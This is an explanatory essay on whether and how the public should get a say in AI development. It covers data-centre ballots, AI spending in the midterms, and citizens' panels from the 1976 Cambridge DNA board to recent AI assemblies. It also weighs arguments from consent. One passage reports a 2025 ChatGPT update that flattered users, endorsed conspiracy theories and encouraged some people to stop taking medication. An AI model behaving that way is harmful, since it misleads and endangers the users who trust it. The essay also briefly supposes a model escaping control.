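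Developers would find statewide and national limits harder to avoid than local ones, though they could still build abroad. Maine's governor vetoed a state moratorium, and an Ohio proposal to ban data centres of 25 megawatts or more did not qualify for the 2026 ballot, although its supporters are still collecting signatures. In March Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on building AI data centres until safeguards are in place.

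These votes should also not be counted as votes to slow AI. WVXU found that Ohioans were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Some voters surely had AI itself in mind, but the ballot questions were not about it. Voters could support a ban despite using a chatbot every day, or oppose one despite fearing superintelligence because their town needs the tax revenue.

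### AI in the midterm elections

Americans chose who writes federal law in the midterms, and AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the outcome. Most of the money went through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two rival groups. Public First, whose funders include Amodei and Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Brockman, spent at least $54 million in support of light federal rules.

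Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve called. Her count combines the two industries, so it does not isolate the effect of AI money.

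The clearest contest over AI rules was a congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost it in June after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, won their seats in November with Public First's support. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both groups largely stopped backing candidates directly in most general elections.

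Voters cared about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Mother Jones cites another poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. Democrats who campaigned against data centres won in Texas and Ohio, and Representative Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

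The Democrats' gains are weak evidence of what voters think about AI. The party gained seats across the country, including in many races where AI was hardly an issue, and each voter had one vote to express a view on prices, immigration, the president and other issues. The two parties also did not offer a clear choice on the pace of AI development. Someone might have voted for a Democrat who opposed a local data centre because they wanted cheaper electricity, a pause in AI research or a check on President Trump.

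An election can settle who holds power, and lawmakers can then act on an issue even if few people voted on it. Before the election, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill's sponsors wanted the ban to be a top priority if Democrats won both houses of Congress. Democrats won the House, but Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", can veto any bill until January 2029. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

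## Panels of ordinary citizens, from recombinant DNA to AI

Voters in the November ballots on data centres could decide without having studied the subject, whereas a citizens' panel is a small group that spends days on the evidence. The panel's conclusion usually binds nobody, however. Organisers have run more than 1,000 such processes worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* The non-profit promotes panels but also describes them as slow, costly and hard to scale up.

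### How a panel works

The body that commissions a panel, usually a ministry or a council, picks the question, pays for the process and should say beforehand what it will do with the answer. In DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, organisers define the issue and set the budget and timetable before the meetings start.

The next step is a lottery with two rounds. Suppose the organisers want 100 members and write to 10,000 random addresses, and 4% of the recipients volunteer. If 240 of these 400 volunteers have degrees, but only 40% of the population does, the organisers draw 40 members from the 240 graduates and 60 from the other 160. Each graduate who volunteered then has a one in six chance of a seat, and each of the other volunteers has a three in eight chance. Real lotteries balance several traits at once, usually by adjusting each volunteer's probability of selection.

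EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers of a panel on AI in French-speaking Switzerland wrote to 7,000 addresses, and 734 people answered the questionnaire. Of these, 177 could give up four days, and 40 took part. The 177 volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The draw for the final group more than corrected the gap in education but only partly corrected the one in politics. People who placed themselves at 8 to 10 on a left-to-right scale made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of the final group. Balancing a panel cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as interest in politics.

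The members then learn about the subject. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one Green, discussed regulation and national control over technology. On the second day, expert witnesses gave talks and answered questions. The choice of witnesses matters a lot because members have little time to find other sources.

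Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where facilitators keep confident speakers from taking over. The Swiss members agreed on their own rules for listening, speaking time and confidentiality. They sorted their concerns into eight clusters by the end of the first weekend, and two weeks later cut these to five. On the last day each group drafted proposals, the whole panel debated them and voted where necessary, and the organisers edited the text on a large screen while everyone watched. The report printed the members' wording unchanged.

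### What a vote of 60 to 40 means

If a panel of 100 voted 60 to 40 for a pause in some kind of AI research, the pollsters' formula for a simple random sample would give a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 9.6 percentage points. As a poll result, the vote would put public support between about 50% and 70%, which barely establishes a majority. The margin would be 15 points with 40 members and three points with about 1,000.

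Panel members resemble the population when they arrive, but they then spend days learning things that most people do not know, so their vote does not measure current opinion. If it estimates anything, it is what the population would conclude after the same hearings, which nobody can observe. The formula for the margin of error also assumes that each answer is independent, but panel members spend days persuading one another, and one forceful member or a lopsided list of witnesses can shift many votes together.

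It is better to judge a panel's vote like a jury's verdict, by whether the members heard both sides and whether anyone pressured them, than by its margin of error. A panel also gives reasons, which outsiders can check. A vote of 60 to 40 after good hearings means that informed people still disagree, and the panel's report should give the minority's reasons too.

Decent evidence suggests that members become informed. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, review studies in which participants gained factual knowledge, changed their minds in response to evidence and became more moderate. They argue for more deliberation, so their selection of studies probably favours it. They also note that citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members, a tiny fraction of the people a decision affects.

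Citizen panels leave everyone who isn't on them uninformed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on panels chosen by lot and should study the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. A panel can reach a careful judgement about AI that non-members have no particular reason to accept.

### The Cambridge review board

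A lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered whether recombinant DNA research could proceed. In 1976, the year after the Asilomar conference, Harvard planned a laboratory there for experiments at P3, the third of four levels of physical containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings in June and July at which scientists debated each other before the city council. On 7 July the council called for a three-month halt to work at the two highest levels, and it later extended the halt. Research at the lower levels continued.

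The city manager then appointed eight residents, four men and four women, to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, chaired it. The other members included a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a former city councillor, a doctor, and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic who later wrote a history of the controversy. The city manager did not choose them by lottery, and by modern standards the board was too small and too well connected to represent the city. But none of its members did recombinant DNA research or stood to gain from it.

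The council asked only whether the proposed experiments could harm public health in Cambridge. The board met about twice a week from late August until the end of the year. It heard from researchers who wanted to begin, scientists who wanted to stop them and federal officials who had worked on the safety guidelines. Late in the process it staged a kind of trial, where the two camps questioned each other and the board questioned both. This tested the evidence better than lectures would have, because each side had a strong motive to find the other's mistakes.

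In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the experiments go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions:

- Researchers working at P3 had to use bacteria weakened enough that very few could survive outside the laboratory.
- Laboratories had to check their bacterial strains for purity and for resistance to antibiotics, and train their staff from a written safety manual.
- They had to monitor whether the bacteria survived in, or escaped with, the people who worked there.
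- Each institution's safety committee had to include a member of the community, and a new city committee would oversee all of them.

The board insisted that choices between the risks and benefits of research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also wrote that the controversy raised deep philosophical questions outside its remit, a partly similar complaint to the one critics made about Asilomar.

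The council turned the advice into an ordinance on 7 February 1977, the first American local law on recombinant DNA. It banned work at the highest containment level. It also applied to everyone in the city, whereas the NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions it funded. Cambridge extended the rules to companies in 1981 and later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so strict rules evidently did not drive the industry away. Some historians think clear rules attracted companies, which is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the attraction of Harvard and MIT.

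The Cambridge board was effective mostly because of its position. The council had halted the work before asking the board to review it, so researchers had a reason to cooperate and could not finish the experiments while the board was still learning. The council also had jurisdiction over the laboratory and could turn the board's recommendation into law. The board's approval meant more because it could have refused.

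### Consensus conferences in Denmark

Unlike Cambridge, which set up its board for a single dispute, Denmark made lay panels a routine part of politics. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament created in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. About 15 lay people spent two weekends preparing. They wrote the questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The panel heard the experts, withdrew to write a statement that all its members could accept, and presented it to politicians and the press. The experts could correct factual errors in the statement but not change its opinions.

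The 1987 panel opposed public funding for gene technology in animals, and parliament left such work out of its first national biotechnology research programme. A 1989 panel rejected food irradiation, except for dried spices, and parliament largely followed it. Some politicians probably already held similar views, so it is hard to say how much the panels influenced these decisions. Parliament did consider the conferences' advice, because it had set up the body that ran them and knew when the advice would arrive. The government withdrew the Board's state funding from 2012, and the Board continued as a private foundation.

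### How often governments take the advice

The best-known figures come from *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published in 2020. The report collected nearly 300 panels and similar processes and found data on follow-up for 55. Public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%.

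These figures probably overstate the influence of panels. Authorities are more likely to keep records of advice they followed, and they tend to commission panels on questions they are willing to have answered, such as those about local planning. Counting recommendations also gives a new leaflet the same weight as a new tax.

Panels on national controversies have had more mixed results. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members and sat from October 2019 to June 2020. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly of 99 citizens voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and the next year 66.4% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. But in 2024 Irish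 voters heavily rejected two amendments on families and care that came out of another assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording.

### Panels on AI

Since 2023, governments, universities, campaigners and companies have run many panels and similar exercises on AI. The main ones differ widely in size and in what happened to their results.

| Exercise | People | Question | What happened to the answer |
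|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | What to do about AI, after a week of events around the Bletchley summit | Recommendations that nobody had promised to answer |
| Meta's forums with Stanford, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | How chatbots should treat users, cultures and data | Advice to Meta |
| Recursive Public, for OpenAI, 2023 | 1,067 | Priorities for governing AI, and whether answers should vary by culture | Report to OpenAI |
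| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 | What principles a chatbot should follow | An experimental model |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | What part AI should play in the European Union | Report for the EU's next five-year agenda |
| Taiwanese assembly, 2024 | 447 | What to do about scam advertisements made with AI | A law |
| Liverpool and Cambridge dialogue, England, 2024 | 40 | How public services should use AI | Material for a university policy programme |
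| Swiss panel, 2025 | 40 | Members chose their own issues | 20 proposals that no authority had promised to answer |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Open to all, with some chosen for live discussion | How AI affects jobs and what the state should do | State agencies must use the findings where practicable |
| EU panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | About 150 | How to strengthen democracy, with AI as one topic | 23 recommendations to the European Commission |

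None of these exercises asked its members whether companies should continue to develop more capable AI. The Taiwanese online forum came closest, because one of its many statements let people agree or disagree that governments should slow AI down. The rest asked how AI should behave, how people should use it, or what governments should do about its effects.

The Taiwanese assembly on scam advertisements had the clearest effect. Fraudsters were using AI to impersonate well-known people such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Tang, then digital minister, describes sending text messages to 200,000 random numbers to ask what the country should do. Thousands volunteered, and organisers chose 447 by lot to mirror the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and an idea went forward only if its author persuaded the rest of the group. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's own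 website, 85% of the assembly agreed on three measures: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for victims' losses, and slowing internet access to platforms that refused to comply. Parliament then passed a law with support from several parties. This is a participant's own account, but the reasons for success resemble those in Cambridge. The question was specific, the government had asked it, and parliament could act on the answer.

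Timing weakened the Belgian panel. Its 60 members, chosen by lot, met over three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium held the EU's rotating presidency. The European Parliament passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on 13 March, before the panel had finished. Members could still influence how the EU applied the law, but the EU had already made the main decisions.

Britain's People's Panel on AI had even less formal standing. Connected by Data, a campaign group that works on public control of data, organised it in the week of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its 11 members attended public events in London, not the summit itself. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a role for citizens in overseeing it. With so few members, the panel mainly demonstrated that lay people could follow the subject in a few days.

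### How the question steers the answer

A September 2024 dialogue in England shows how a narrow question can steer people away from a subject they care about. In *AI and the Missions for Government*, Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer (2024) report on 40 people who each received £180 for a one-day workshop in Liverpool or Cambridge. Organisers asked them to discuss how AI could serve four of the new government's goals, on health, crime, education and energy. Many participants raised job losses unprompted in the opening conversations. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the focus on public services then shifted the discussion away from that worry, and participants talked instead about AI freeing nurses and teachers from paperwork. The discussion was useful for its purpose, but it is not good evidence that people are relaxed about jobs.

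The Swiss panel is more interesting because its members chose the issues. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of the panel's 20 proposals would slow or stop AI development. Members asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent audit body, and limits on the decisions that AI systems can make on their own. They wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but concluded that politicians should act faster.

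Perhaps the members considered a slowdown and rejected it, or perhaps it seemed pointless in a country without a leading AI company. The source of their information may also have mattered. The centre that organised and partly paid for the panel supplied its main speaker, and one proposal asks for lasting public funding for research at universities including EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone steered them. Still, members left with a more favourable view of AI on average, and a panel with a critic as its main speaker might have reached different conclusions.

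The two newest official exercises also do not address the pace of development. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) announced that any Californian could comment online about AI and work, and might be able to join live discussions in the summer. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 21 May tells state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", a loose duty but more than most panels get. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the European Commission said that the 23 recommendations of its panel on democratic resilience would inform its work. Those recommendations concern democracy in general, so they pose little threat to AI companies.

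### What the companies asked

AI companies have run some of the largest public consultations. In Meta's first, in 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. Meta then held two forums on generative AI. Rose, who worked on the programme, says it has since become an effort by several companies to ask people how to design AI. These forums use a method developed at Stanford that surveys people before and after they discuss balanced briefing materials, so a company can see how their views changed.

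In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to try out ways of gathering public input. One team came from the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used Polis, an online tool on which participants vote on each other's statements and add their own. The team recruited participants through social media, newsletters and personal networks. In the international group of 528, just over half worked in or around AI and about 65% were men. Recruiting this way was good for collecting ideas but would be a poor way to represent the public.

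People agreed more easily on broad priorities than on a concrete choice. In the exercise that set the agenda, at least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements. A youth group considering whether a chatbot's answers should vary with local culture reached that level of agreement on only 2 of 51. People voted 195 to 74 against having ChatGPT follow a country's laws where those laws ignore human rights, but 144 to 106 for having it reflect tradition in very religious countries. A decision about the pace of AI would be at least as concrete, so near-unanimous support for "safe AI" is weak evidence of what people would choose.

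Devine and colleagues acknowledged that their pilot lacked the firm link to a decision that vTaiwan had through Taiwan's parliament, and urged OpenAI to connect future exercises to outcomes that matter to participants. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of asking more than 1,000 people from various countries to judge sample answers, and used them to change parts of its rules for model behaviour.

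Anthropic's experiment went furthest technically. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Researchers condensed the results into a "constitution", a written set of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on this constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore takes this as proof that public input can improve a model. But she points out that when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a small internal team had written it, with comments from the model and a few outside experts.

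The companies chose these questions, which are sensible for a company to ask about its product. But someone who thinks the product should not exist cannot express that view by helping to write its principles.

### Proposals for AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued since 2023 for a worldwide assembly on AI. An early sketch, published in Fortune (2023), would combine a global assembly with local ones. It was modelled on the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which had four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens, a multilingual website with 5 million visitors and events with 700,000 participants. The conference showed that organisers can manage this scale, but its results were less encouraging. The European Parliament asked for a convention to revise the EU's treaties afterwards, and national leaders never called one.

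Her August 2026 plan has three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots, which reach hundreds of millions of people, to ask what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft statement within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, ideally along with referendums, and a global assembly would ratify or replace the text. In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a more specific task for such an assembly, setting the pace of frontier AI, because they see the AI race as partly a problem of trust between rivals.

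Kevin Frazier's plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) is smaller and deals with model behaviour. It would choose 100 Americans at random for two-year terms and give them three months of briefing on AI. They would then select three model constitutions from those submitted by companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. Only companies whose models followed one of the three could sell them to the federal government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models trained on each constitution but would not choose among the constitutions.

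Campaigners are trying to bring citizens into United Nations talks on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, alongside its scientific panel, to build agreement among countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Citizens' Track on AI is a coalition that wants community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of these talks. It launched a white paper around the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva in July, then sent recommendations for the next one. In September it was still running workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

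### Who would convene them, and who would pay

Landemore's August plan relies on the companies to host the first tier, governments to fund the last, and the UN to act as convener. She admits that using chatbots has drawbacks. Their users do not represent humanity, and when *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries, the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A company that summarises the world's views on AI through its own model also has an obvious interest in the summary. She proposes having several models check each other and humans correct them later. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models away from formal decisions, and an official statement on what AI may never do seems close enough to a formal decision for their caution to apply.

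The assembly in the September proposal would be harder to convene because it is supposed to be independent of companies and national governments, the bodies with the money to hold it and the power to carry out its decisions. Foundations could pay for it, and it could build on existing work. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a Global Citizens' Assembly was being set up, with an initial focus on climate. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a cheaper option, an expert group with money to commission deliberation on AI from existing panels.

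A world assembly also needs a way to divide its seats. If 100 seats followed population, India and China would each have about 17 and the United States about four. That is fair if everyone on Earth has an equal stake in AI, but it would be difficult to persuade Congress to let such a body decide how fast American companies develop it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could settle how much weight different groups should have, though someone would still have to choose that council.

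Frazier's council would be easier to set up, because one government would convene and presumably pay for it. Its weak point is who would supply its information and options. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, and an ordinary group would need 100,000 signatures to submit a constitution, while a company could submit one without any. Members could end up choosing among documents that companies had written.

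### Speed

Cambridge took seven months from the halt to the ordinance, and the French climate convention lasted nine. Anthropic's latest delay in training is at least six weeks. A panel that began studying a particular model would probably report after the company had replaced it. Under Frazier's proposal, the government's testing centre could recall the council if capabilities changed, but the council would still need time to discuss the change.

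Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that panels are well suited to deciding what risks a society will accept, and to judging afterwards whether officials respected those limits. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which needs specialists, speed and sometimes secret information. Under this proposal, officials would act in an emergency within limits that a panel had set beforehand.

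This division seems right, and it fits the proposals for legal limits on AI better than an assembly that adjusts the pace of development month by month. A panel could decide, for example, how sure developers must be that they can control a model before they train a stronger one. Experts would then judge whether a given model met the standard. But a panel's standard may be too vague to apply, and whoever interprets it would regain much of the power the panel was supposed to hold.

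The council in Cambridge gained time another way, by stopping the work first. That would be the natural model for a panel on whether to continue developing advanced AI, but it needs someone who can order the pause and is willing to wait for an answer.

### Would companies and governments comply?

Landemore compares her global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which others can cite against them. She does not expect it to bind anyone in court, but says that those who refused could lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. Withholding chips would work only if the countries that control them took part. The United States is one of them, and its president told the UN in September that his government would only encourage superintelligence. A norm that gains force over decades would also come late, since AI developers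 expect decisive changes within a few years.

A citizens' body inside a company would have more immediate power. Democracy Without Borders published a 2024 proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or to replace the appointed directors with one. The assembly could then order OpenAI to pause, but the order would not bind its rivals, and the people who now control OpenAI would have to give up that control voluntarily.

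Frazier's plan has the most practical incentive, because companies that ignored the council would lose federal contracts. He thinks few would do so, and he expects businesses and other buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard. But the federal government would first have to impose the requirement on itself, and in September it preferred a voluntary accord in which companies check themselves. The council also would not consider whether anyone should train more powerful models, so a company could comply fully while speeding up development.

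The Citizens' Track would take the most steps to affect companies. Communities would have to hold assemblies, participants in the UN Dialogue would have to listen to them, governments in the Dialogue would have to agree, and some of those governments would have to regulate companies. But the early steps need nobody's permission, and a record of what communities in many countries want might help any government that later decides to act.

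California may be a better place than the UN to try a citizens' panel on whether to continue developing advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, and the state has a public programme whose findings its agencies must use where they can. It could draw 100 residents by lot, let supporters and opponents of a slowdown question each other as the scientists did in Cambridge, and ask the residents under what conditions, if any, companies in the state should train more capable models. California would be the first government to ask citizens this question, though their answer might only be advisory because, as with a state ballot measure, companies could move away or Congress could intervene.

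## Should the public be asked first? The arguments

Critics of technology policy have long complained that governments and companies wait until a powerful technology has arrived, then ask people only how to live with it. The strongest version of this complaint is that there is never a right time to ask whether to have the technology at all. While it is new, officials think it is too early to ask because nobody knows what it will do. Once people know, it is too late because jobs, investments and habits depend on it.

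### Where the complaint comes from

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this problem the dilemma of control. A society can easily change a technology early on, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this is partly because people and institutions adjust to a technology, and those who gain from it then obstruct attempts to control it.

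Collingridge thought control was possible. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He favoured many small installations over a few huge ones, and wanted societies to keep alternatives available. He thought a technology became hard to correct when other systems depended on it, when rivals competed to perfect it instead of looking for alternatives, when experts with a stake in it deflected criticism, and when it needed large installations that took years to build.

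Frontier AI has all of these features to some degree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that by 2030 a single training run could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A finished model, though, can be easy to withdraw. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users, agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The investment, the rivalry between developers and any lasting harm a model does before it is withdrawn are hard to reverse.

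Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was also vague about what counted as "early" and "late". For AI, this depends on the decision. It is late to ask whether chatbots should exist, but still early to ask about superintelligence. Because nobody has built superintelligence, though, people would have to answer with little evidence.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) compares introducing a technology to passing a law, because both set rules that people may live under for generations. He separates the choice of whether to adopt a technology from later choices about its design, and argues that people have by far the most freedom to choose when the technology is new.

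One of his examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner found no plot to drive out small farmers. The industry had already changed by the time lawyers for a group of farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on machines that benefited a few private interests.

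Sheila Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha make a similar comparison for biotechnology in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They write that the arrival of a far-reaching technology such as CRISPR resembles a moment of lawmaking or constitutional change, when a society considers which future it wants. In *A prudent moratorium on editing our genes*, they warn that without democratic debate, people end up governed by technologies whose effects they did not foresee.

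In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Jasanoff proposed that governments examine uncertain technologies under four headings: framing (what the purpose is and who defined it), vulnerability (who might get hurt), distribution (who gains and who loses) and learning (how society will learn from experience). Framing matters most here, because an official who asks how AI can help hospitals has already assumed that hospitals will use it.

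### New technology as an experiment on society

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing a new technology is an experiment on the people who live with it. Introducing Google Glass, a computer worn like glasses, was an experiment because nobody had enough experience to predict its effects on society, whereas building another bridge to a familiar design is not, because engineers have seen how such bridges behave.

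Doctors need patients' informed consent to experiment on them, so it seems natural to demand the same for technology. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) compares a revolutionary cancer drug, for which regulators would have insisted on a decade of trials, with the iPhone, for which nobody did, though it changed how a large part of humanity spends its day.

Van de Poel, however, thinks individual consent does not work for technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology affects. If each of them had to agree, any one person could veto something that benefits millions. And with a truly new technology, the information people would need for informed consent may not exist yet.

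He therefore replaces individual consent with collective approval, which must come from a democratically legitimate body and is one of 16 conditions in his framework. To keep a majority from sacrificing a minority, he adds that people should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and that society should share the hazards and benefits fairly and protect vulnerable people. He also requires that someone be able and willing to stop the experiment.

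Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adapt, rather than try to predict every effect first. This is sensible when early mistakes are small, as with the ChatGPT update. It is much less reassuring if the first serious mistake could be a model that escapes control, because society might not get the chance to learn from it.

The idea of consulting people early also reached governments. In 2000 a House of Lords committee acknowledged that several controversies had made the British public distrust official science. Over the following years, researchers called for "upstream" engagement, involving the public before the main decisions. But Genus and Stirling report that critics found many of the resulting exercises had little effect, because institutions made the important commitments elsewhere, often even earlier. Genus and Stirling also criticise the European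 Union for treating innovation as good in general, and for starting with a favoured technology and then looking for problems it might solve.

### The argument from consent, applied to AI

In 2023 Sigal Samuel asked in Vox whether AI companies had ever asked if people wanted superintelligence. She objected that public debate was only about how to control such a system, as if everyone had already agreed that it should exist. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told her that AI companies held so much power that people could no longer collectively suggest that nobody build it. Samuel also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that he was unsure how much permission AI developers needed before irrevocably changing society.

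Others have since made related arguments about how AI systems behave. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that small groups inside companies write the rules in private, and gives Meta's internal guidelines as an example. Frazier adds that Anthropic and its rivals train their models on principles developed without formal democratic oversight. He expects a mass movement against AI to become more likely if companies ignore their "social licence", the informal public acceptance that any business needs. Landemore observes that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future without explaining how the public would take part.

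The argument that these writers share, with its steps made explicit, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developing more capable AI could greatly change nearly everyone's life, and some of the changes could be irreversible.
2. People should have a say before anyone makes a decision that could do this to them, and refusing should be an option.
3. Refusing becomes harder as people and institutions come to depend on a technology.
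4. Elections and markets have not given people this say.
5. Therefore someone should ask the public before companies develop much more capable AI, and should accept "stop" as an answer.

The weakest step in the argument is the principle that people should have a say beforehand, because in its general form it would cover far too much. Samuel acknowledges that the inventors of the printing press and the telegraph did not ask society's permission, and few people now think they should have. She thinks the principle applies to technologies that could wipe out humanity or make it subservient to another species.

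This narrower principle is much easier to defend, but it covers AI only if AI could do such harm, which some researchers doubt. Supporters can reply that the heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) also quotes Anthropic conceding that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible.

The principle also leaves open what counts as having a say. It might require a referendum, or a vote in an elected legislature might be enough. Samuel's main example of acting in advance is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which reserved the moon for peaceful purposes and barred states from keeping nuclear weapons in space. The treaty is a good precedent for early limits but a weaker one for asking the public, because governments negotiated it.

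### Expertise and unsettled opinions

Most people cannot judge whether a training run is dangerous, so specialists should make that technical judgement. Some people conclude that specialists should also decide whether to accept the danger. But that decision depends partly on how much people value the benefit, and machine learning researchers have no special training in judging this.

Observer answers the objection by citing the Cambridge review board, whose lay members recommended safeguards much like those the scientists at Asilomar had proposed. But the board members had months to study the subject, so the example supports panels more than a ballot in which many voters have heard no evidence.

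Experts can also be wrong as a group. Collingridge thought that they tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling recount one of his cases, the scientist Kehoe, who was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure, and so few people dominated the field that little could correct him. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

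The public's views are also unsettled. Poll answers shift with the wording, and Rose notes that although most people want policy action on AI, few agree on what to do first or who should do it. A government could reasonably say there is no clear public will to follow.

However, voters decide many issues on which opinion is unsettled, and experts have not settled their views on AI either. Amodei's answer to who should set limits on AI changed between September and November. Unsettled opinion is a good reason to let people hear the evidence before they answer, and to ask them again later. Approval need not be permanent. Van de Poel's conditions require that someone be able to adapt or stop the experiment, so people could approve the next generation of models without approving the one after it.

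### Whether users and voters have already consented

More than a billion people use AI, which looks like a kind of consent. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* cites figures from Landemore: ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, Gemini had more than 900 million, and Meta reported a billion for its assistant. Most users chose to sign up, and many would be annoyed to lose the service.

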